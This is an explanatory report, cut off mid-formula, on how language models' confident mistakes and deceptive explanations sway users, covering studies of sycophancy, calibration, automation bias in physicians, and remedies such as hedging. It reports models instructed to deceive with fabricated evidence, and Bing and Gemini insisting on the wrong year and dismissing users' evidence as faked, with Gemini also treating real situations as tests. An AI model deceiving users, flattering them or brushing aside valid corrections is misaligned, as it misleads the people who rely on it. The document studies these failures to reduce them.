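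In all these experiments the model could exchange several messages with each person, so they can't show how much its persuasiveness depended on the reasons it gave. Simply stating that the deadline is 31 October might have worked nearly as well. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with and without explanations. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from GPT-3, half of which was wrong, and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a short reason. For example, to support a false headline about an event that Planned Parenthood had supposedly announced, GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour.

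The average ratings below follow from the regression results that Danry and colleagues published.

| Feedback | Rating of false headlines | Rating of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label accounted for most of the change in ratings. Compared with a correct label, it raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true headlines by 1.01. Adding an explanation to the wrong label shifted each rating by another 0.25 points. That was enough for people to rate false headlines slightly higher than true ones.

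Another 610 people did the same task with trivia, and the explanations added almost nothing to the effect of a wrong label. A wrong label alone raised the rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and a wrong label with an explanation raised it to 3.47. The rating of true statements fell from 3.81 to 2.43 with a wrong label alone and to 2.25 with an explanation as well, but the extra drop was not statistically significant. A filing deadline resembles trivia in that most people have little to go on beyond what they are told, so the model's first plain statement of the date may do much of the harm before it gives any reasons. This is consistent with the claim-density results, because GPT-3's brief explanations contained only a claim or two, while the political experiments gave people many more.

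The title of the 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, is a stronger conclusion than the data supports. Deceptive explanations did move people's ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points further than honest ones. But people's first ratings were probably closer to the truth than to the falsehood, which would have left deceptive explanations more room to move them, as in the quiz. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

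People resisted bad logic somewhat better than bad facts. For false headlines, ratings were about 0.2 points lower when the explanation, even if true, would not have proved GPT-3's verdict. For true headlines that GPT-3 called false, the logic made no difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more easily misled by an explanation.

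### From instructed falsehoods to honest mistakes

The truth constraint probably wouldn't correct a mistaken model. GPT-4o could follow the instruction because it could identify, at least roughly, which of its claims were false. A model that gives the October deadline by mistake can't identify that error. If a developer tells it to use only accurate claims, it will still give October, because everything in its training text supports that date. The instruction might remove some of the reasons it made up, such as the claim that amendments take effect a year later, but leave the wrong date in place. GPT-5.2's resistance has the same limit, since a model can refuse to promote a falsehood only if it can identify it as false.

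Mistaken models may also invent less than models with permission to lie. When Gemini's prompt allowed it to make up evidence, 88.6 percent of its claims were false. A model defending the old deadline can cite real statutes and forms, so it may need to invent little. That wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive, since the bunking conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief. An honest model with outdated information can mislead in the same way as paltering, using only true statements to support a false conclusion, without any instruction to deceive.

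The wrong answers in the quiz were also less believable than many honest mistakes. One question asked whether Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong" was the first person on the moon, and another offered "Jack F. Kennedy" as the best-selling author of all time. Answers like these are hard to argue for convincingly, so the 15-point loss of accuracy may be too low an estimate for a more plausible error, such as an outdated deadline.

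Other differences could make the experiments overstate the harm. In the quiz, Claude usually had the right answer and could prepare a story to explain it away, as it did when it assigned the Beagle to Captain Cook. A mistaken model lacks the right answer, so it can't prepare in this way and may have no good reply when the taxpayer quotes the official notice. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure, while the taxpayer begins with a correct belief and a reason for it.

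Most importantly, the models in these experiments were instructed to persist. Liu and colleagues told theirs never to add a disclaimer, and Costello and colleagues told theirs to argue like a confident expert. If an ordinary chatbot drops the October date as soon as the taxpayer objects, its other five reasons hardly matter, however persuasive they would have been.

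## How often a mistaken model sounds sure and holds its position

The taxpayer faces all six reasons for October only if the model gives the wrong date, presents it as certain, and keeps defending it after she objects. Each step has a rate. The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. The sure-when-wrong rate is the share of those wrong answers that the model presents as certain. The holding rate is the share of those confident wrong answers that the model keeps defending when a user disputes them.

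Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 questions, supposing that users dispute every answer.

| | Answers | Sound certain | Sound certain, and the model holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 800 | 720 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 750 |

The share of questions that end in wrongful insistence is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 3 percent. Each rate must cover only the answers left from the previous step. In the bottom row, 86 percent of answers sound certain and the model holds its position on 87 percent of those. Using those rates instead would give 0.10 × 0.86 × 0.87, or about 7.5 percent. That is two and a half times the correct figure, because the bottom row mostly describes right answers, which this model states more firmly and defends more often.

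### Being wrong, and being sure

The error rate depends heavily on the questions. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small, freely available models two multiple-choice exams. Qwen3-4B got 34 percent wrong on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and 14 percent wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The large commercial models of 2026 presumably do much better on both. But these exams can't show how often a model would answer "I don't know", since it has to pick a letter, and their averages don't give the error rate for a particular question like the taxpayer's. If a deadline changed after the model's training text ends and the model can't look it up, the error rate for that question is close to 100 percent.

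The sure-when-wrong rate depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance. To test a model, researchers group its answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. The numbers below are again invented.

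| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 8 points. This model gave 245 wrong answers, 75 of them (31 percent) with 95 percent confidence, its highest level. With perfect calibration, it would have given 165 wrong answers, 25 of them (15 percent) still with 95 percent confidence.

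Evidence is mixed on whether real models' confidence matches their accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale*, a 2026 article on how reliable users find models, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The stage of training may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or ratings of its answers, and less well calibrated afterwards.

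Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by looking at the probability it assigns to its answer, asking it how sure it is, or checking whether its repeated answers agree. Probability and agreement don't measure how sure a reply sounds. A model asked about a tax deadline could give October a probability of 60 percent and still write "The deadline is 31 October", and the taxpayer would see only that sentence.

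### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen from those it has. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample misses, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this share is also an approximate minimum for the model's error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains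 no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

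They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a chance *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the article prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60 percent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

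This argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of today's overconfidence it causes. Human raters may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can get more reward by bluffing.

Neither explanation fits the October date very well. The model isn't guessing, so better scoring would not teach it to hesitate.

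### Errors made with high certainty

A developer could have a model stay silent when its confidence falls below some threshold, which would prevent wrong answers if they always came with low confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They then measured each model's certainty in three ways, including the probability it gave to the start of its answer, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

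Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Models further trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use, were worse. About 20 percent of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of its instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The largest model was no better than a smaller one from the same family.

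Some of these errors were not random. When Simhi and colleagues compared two settings, one Llama model's high-certainty errors overlapped by 27 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for errors picked at random.

Simhi and colleagues picked settings that they expected to cause errors, and they left out questions on which a model is consistently and confidently wrong, which is the taxpayer's problem. The range of 10 to 40 percent therefore doesn't show how often chatbots in general are sure when they are wrong. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers that a model gives with unusually high confidence "delusions", and reports that they persist despite counterevidence and are harder to eliminate than other errors. If so, models hold their position more often on confident mistakes than on mistakes in general.

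### What happens when someone objects

Researchers test whether a model holds its position by asking it a question with a known answer, disputing its reply, and recording its final answer. The answer may change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of this research is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy, so most of it counts changes from right to wrong.

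In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers with replies such as "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and one from a user who claimed a doctorate in linguistics. They kept only tasks on which a model beat random guessing by at least five points, because a model closer to chance had little accuracy to lose. According to Lee's summary, models often dropped correct answers, and the wording of the challenge mattered. A well-known 2023 test by Sharma and colleagues, as described in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), also counts only correct answers that the model reverses, so a model that defended every answer, right or wrong, would get a perfect score.

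SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, records changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right. According to *FIGS* (2026), it asks mathematical and medical questions, then disputes the answer in four increasingly forceful ways: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. *PARROT* (2025) puts SycEval's overall sycophancy rate at about 58 percent, but most of those changes were from wrong to right. *FIGS* objects that a single label covers both a model that yields to pressure and one that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge.

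When the model starts out wrong, SycEval's design is close to the tax dispute because the challenger argues for the right answer, though the challenger's evidence may be false. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses the same test, has a language model invent convincing support for the correct answer. The 58 percent figure can't be used to work out how often a mistaken model resisted, because it combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong and doesn't include the number of answers that were wrong at the start.

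Such figures also depend on small choices in the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audited SycEval and found that the position of a formatting instruction changed how often models gave in to challenges. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a challenger who names another answer usually sways a model more than one who only expresses doubt.

Lee's experiment allows a rough estimate of how often a mistaken model holds its position. After each answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) before giving its final answer. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the corrections.

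| Model and exam | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 13.6% | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 12.6% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 19.7% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 3.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

So these models failed to correct between half and two-thirds of their errors. They held their position at most that often, because in some cases they will have switched to a different wrong option. The figure also covers all wrong answers, not just the confident ones. Confidence probably affects whether a model keeps its answer. In comparisons between a right answer that Qwen3-4B later abandoned and one that it kept, the abandoned answer had the lower initial confidence about 80 percent of the time.

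A model's final multiple-choice answer can also differ from what the rest of its reply suggests. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened about 80 percent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. A user might well take the concession as agreement.

Qwen3-4B corrected only 12 percent of its wrong MMLU answers when it was limited to 96 tokens, compared with 43 percent when it could write more, presumably because it had no room to work through the question again. Shortening replies to make a mistaken model less persuasive may therefore also make it miss more of its own mistakes.

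### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how much an objection should change a model's answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it the answer and accuracy rate of an invented second model, which let them vary the advice freely. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in some trials and hid it behind a placeholder in others. When the advice contradicted that answer, Gemma changed it in 39 percent of trials if it was visible and in 85 percent if it was hidden.

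Suppose that a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

That is a drop of 17 points. When Gemma could see its own answer, it overreacted to contrary advice by a factor of about two, which in this example would lower its confidence to 46 percent and make it switch. But seeing its answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points, which would bring it back up to 67 percent. These are averages applied to a single case, but they illustrate how a model can give too much weight both to criticism and to its own earlier words, which are always visible to it in an ordinary chat.

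Kumaran and colleagues also asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5 percent of trials and kept the obvious error in the rest. Some of the trials included advice that endorsed the error, and no user was involved.

The taxpayer names another date and can quote the notice, which gives the model more information than Lee's challenger did. The model should therefore hold its position less often. But in two well-known disputes about the date, models rejected evidence from users who were right.

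### Two arguments about what year it is

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where he could see *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was due in December 2022, and said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user said that his phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or had the wrong settings, and later told him to admit that he was wrong and apologise. Pringle (2023) reports the exchange in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*.

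The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced parts of the exchange on his blog, notes that Bing first gave the correct date, 12 February 2023, and only then began to argue that the year was 2022. The evidence is the user's screenshots. Microsoft's spokesperson didn't dispute them when Fortune asked, and said the company expected mistakes during the preview. Microsoft later restricted interactions with the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

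The second dispute took place in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3. With its search tool off, the model denied that it was 2025. It dismissed his evidence as fabricated (Storyboard18, *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, 2025) and suggested that he was trying to trick it (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). Once it could search the web, it conceded and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock" (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*). All three stories rely on Karpathy's own posts.

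Other users have seen something similar in Gemini's written reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model often treats a real situation as a fabricated test. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that Gemini treated dates in 2026 as hypothetical, though it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

People shared these exchanges because they were funny, so they aren't good evidence of how often models insist on a mistake. They also didn't do much harm, since both users knew what year it was. But the mistake in Karpathy's case closely resembles the one about the deadline, since both come from outdated training text. Gemini changed its position when it could check for itself, which suggests that giving the model access to the tax office's website would help the taxpayer more than any argument she could make.

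### Whether training against flattery makes models stubborn

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training that rewards answers people like. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters and the models trained on their choices often rate flattering answers above truthful corrections. *Locating Sycophancy* cites contrary evidence that large models already agree with users before such training, and that in one experiment the training did not change this tendency. Whatever the cause, one remedy is to subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the model's reward.

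A model could avoid the penalty by never changing its answers, even when they are wrong. When Lee made OLMo-2 respond to the challenge without reasoning first, it never abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. It would get a perfect score on a test that counts only abandoned right answers.

Two experiments provide more direct evidence, though neither involved training a model. Both used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it writes. Lee computed the pattern from the difference between cases where a model kept a right answer and cases where it dropped one. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest version reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero. The share of wrong answers the model corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy stayed the same. The method had little or no useful effect in the other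 two models Lee steered.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B towards disagreement. The model's agreement fell by 89 percent on topics such as cats versus dogs, where it had agreed with whichever side the user took. Its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14 to 20 percent, depending on the analysis, a side effect that a test using only false statements would not have shown.

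Some evidence suggests that a model's tendency to correct wrong answers can be separate from its tendency to abandon right ones. Lee trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal activity to predict whether the model would correct a wrong answer, then tested whether it could also predict when the model would abandon a right one. It could when replies were cut short, but not when the model could write at length. The steering test on Qwen3-4B made the model answer without reasoning, so its side effect might have been smaller with full replies. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference in either direction.

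Lee also tried applying the steering only when a second classifier judged the first answer to be right. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points. So making a model firm only when it is right depends on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones, and an outdated deadline that the training text repeats many times will probably be mistaken for a right answer.

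## What users do with a model's honest mistakes

When a model can't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers, its users have to. Several experiments have tested how well people do this, using errors a model made while attempting to answer correctly. People read an answer, usually with some reasons, and decided what to believe. They couldn't object and get a reply, so the results show how readily people accept an honest mistake before the model has responded to any objections.

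*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 80 paid online workers judged whether claims were true, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool people. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, much as a search engine would return them. A third saw the claim and a paragraph in which GPT-3.5, working from the same passages, gave a verdict and its reasons.

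Accuracy was 59 percent with the claim alone, 73 percent with the search results and 74 percent with the explanations. On average, the explanations seem the better choice, because reading one took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the search results. But the average doesn't show how accuracy differed on the 22 percent of claims where GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
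|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and search results | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people 14 percentage points less accurate than having no help. Adding the search results may have raised accuracy a little, from 35 to 43 percent, but the difference could easily be chance. People who saw both spent as long reading as those who saw only the search results, so they don't seem to have skipped the evidence.

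The right explanations were still more persuasive than the wrong ones. They eliminated 67 percent of people's errors (26 out of 39), while the wrong ones eliminated 29 percent of their right answers (14 out of 49). The gap was smaller in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where Claude defended falsehoods on instruction rather than by honest mistake. The figures there were 41 and 22 percent.

Part of that advantage may be specific to models from 2023. When people reached the right judgment despite a wrong explanation, about 41 percent of the reasons they gave cited contradictions within the explanation. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would make their mistakes harder to catch. Each group had only 16 people,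 so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Wrong verdicts on headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model's fact checks of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its fact checks, unlike those by humans, did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

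People believed true headlines less when the model mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when the model expressed uncertainty about them. The second effect may occur because people expect a fact checker to flag false headlines, and take anything short of that as a partial endorsement.

Some participants could choose whether to see the fact checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. They may have been more credulous to begin with, so this doesn't show that the fact checks caused the difference.

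People misled by a model may still have some doubts. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, had crowd workers judge statements with and without a model's labels and explanations. Wrong labels misled them, but they were less confident in the mistakes they made by relying on the model. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who talked to Claude were more confident than people who worked alone. Their average confidence includes their right answers, so the two results don't directly conflict. But people may also have fewer doubts after a conversation with a model than after seeing its label.

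### Doctors and patients

Medical trials test whether expertise protects people from a model's errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received unaltered, error-free recommendations. The other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

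The physicians with flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If they did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But the control group had good advice on every case, so this figure includes the missing benefit of good advice as well as any drop below what the physicians could have scored alone. The researchers also wrote the errors in themselves, so these were not a model's honest mistakes.

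Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that a model made on its own. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical texts, and could then change their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a freely available model.

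Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64 percent of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 percent, interval 22 to 49).

Those 48 cases resemble the tax dispute more closely than the experiments with instructed falsehoods do, because the user started with the right answer and the model was wrong without being told to be. In about a third of them, the specialist deferred to the model after reading a single answer. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing CORA, so a few physicians might have changed their minds anyway.

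The physicians also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. They also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a citation supported it, 77 percent of the time compared with 34 percent. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and a physician already inclined to switch may read a citation more generously. Ignoring citations would still be a mistake, because CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most physicians found a supporting citation and on 66 percent of the others. A citation misleads when it actually supports the wrong answer, as last year's tax guidance would support the October deadline.

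### How far expertise protects people

In a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in several ways. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the results of the version published in August 2026. Explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than with any other kind of explanation. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

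Experience also helped, though only partly, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which they had invented but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without arguments, so the result shows how much a good track record alone can mislead readers.

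Experts resisted wrong advice better than novices in these studies, but the studies differ on whether experts resisted it well. That may depend on whether experts can check the advice against something they already know. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study faced difficult questions in their own field, and cited sources may have seemed more reliable than their memories. The taxpayer is not a tax expert, but she knows something about this point that the model doesn't.

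Columbia DBMI also reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. The taxpayer had made up her mind before she read the model's answer, which should make her less likely to defer to it.

Equally deferential users can get very different results, depending on how often the AI is right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with the help of an image model. They sided with the model against their own first judgment 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the image model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the model's error and became less accurate as a result.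 That is a tenth of the model's errors, but only 0.2 percent of all readings.

### Hedging, and a test for remedies

When a warning makes people doubt a model, they reject more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. The warning is useful only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. In a hypothetical case, a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Users accept every answer it states plainly but reject a quarter of those it hedges, for example by writing "I'm not sure, but".

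| What the model hedges | Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | Right answers rejected, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
| 12 wrong answers and 24 right ones | 3 (15%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones | 4 (20%) | 2 (2.5%) |

Hedging every answer fails the test, because acceptance of right and wrong answers falls by the same share. The model in the second row passes, but its users still reject more right answers than wrong ones, because far more of its answers are right. If rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, hedging does more good than harm only when most of the hedged answers are wrong, as in the last row. The share of wrong answers can be lower if doubtful users look up the answer instead of rejecting it, since checking a correct tax deadline takes only a few minutes on the tax office's website.

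Models could hedge much better than at random. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability models assigned to their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, their estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

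They also found a discrimination gap between the models and their readers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models had assigned higher confidence to the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers had done so only 59 or 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

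In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the model write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt, as they should. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits the earlier finding that long replies persuade people, and suggests that part of the effect has little to do with the quality of the reasons.

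The researchers then simulated hedges that matched the model's confidence. They went back through the responses they already had and kept only those where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer in which the model had little confidence. In this subset, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The participants couldn't check other sources, and a warning is more useful to someone who can, such as the taxpayer.

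A trial with physicians suggests that a warning specific to each case can improve decisions too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

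The published average combines cases with good and bad advice. Half of the cases had errors, so for the average to rise, the gain from resisting bad advice must have exceeded any loss from doubting good advice. It is less clear that the method would work for honest mistakes. Three other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a fourth model's text, but models trained on similar text may make the same honest mistakes. If all of them learned the old tax deadline, the traffic light would wrongly show green for October.

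Hedging based on the model's own confidence has the same weakness. A model could instead hedge based on the kind of question, warning users about any date or rule that may have changed since its training. It would then attach warnings to many correct deadlines, but checking a deadline is a small inconvenience compared with a penalty for filing late.

### Hearing both sides

Another remedy is to give the user arguments against the model's answer as well as for it. Si and colleagues had another group read two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, without a verdict. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a similar idea on people who could hardly check the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam,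 along with answers by DeepSeek R1, and paid them for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

The next table shows the share of answers that people accepted. The figures for Si and colleagues show how often people agreed with GPT-3.5's verdict, whether or not they had seen it. Those for Palod and colleagues are calculated from their published accuracy measures.

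| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Arguments for one side | 87% | 65% |
| Si and colleagues | Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
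| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In both experiments, hearing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, compared with hearing one-sided arguments. In the first, acceptance fell by 21 points for wrong answers and 14 for right ones. In the second, it fell by about 11 and 7.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides. One-sided arguments also helped somewhat, raising acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be chance.

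Even if the estimates are accurate, hearing both sides helps overall only when the model is wrong fairly often. In Si and colleagues' experiment, it prevents 21 errors per 100 wrong answers and causes 14 per 100 right ones. If *e* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the two effects cancel out when

21*e* = 14(1 − *e*),

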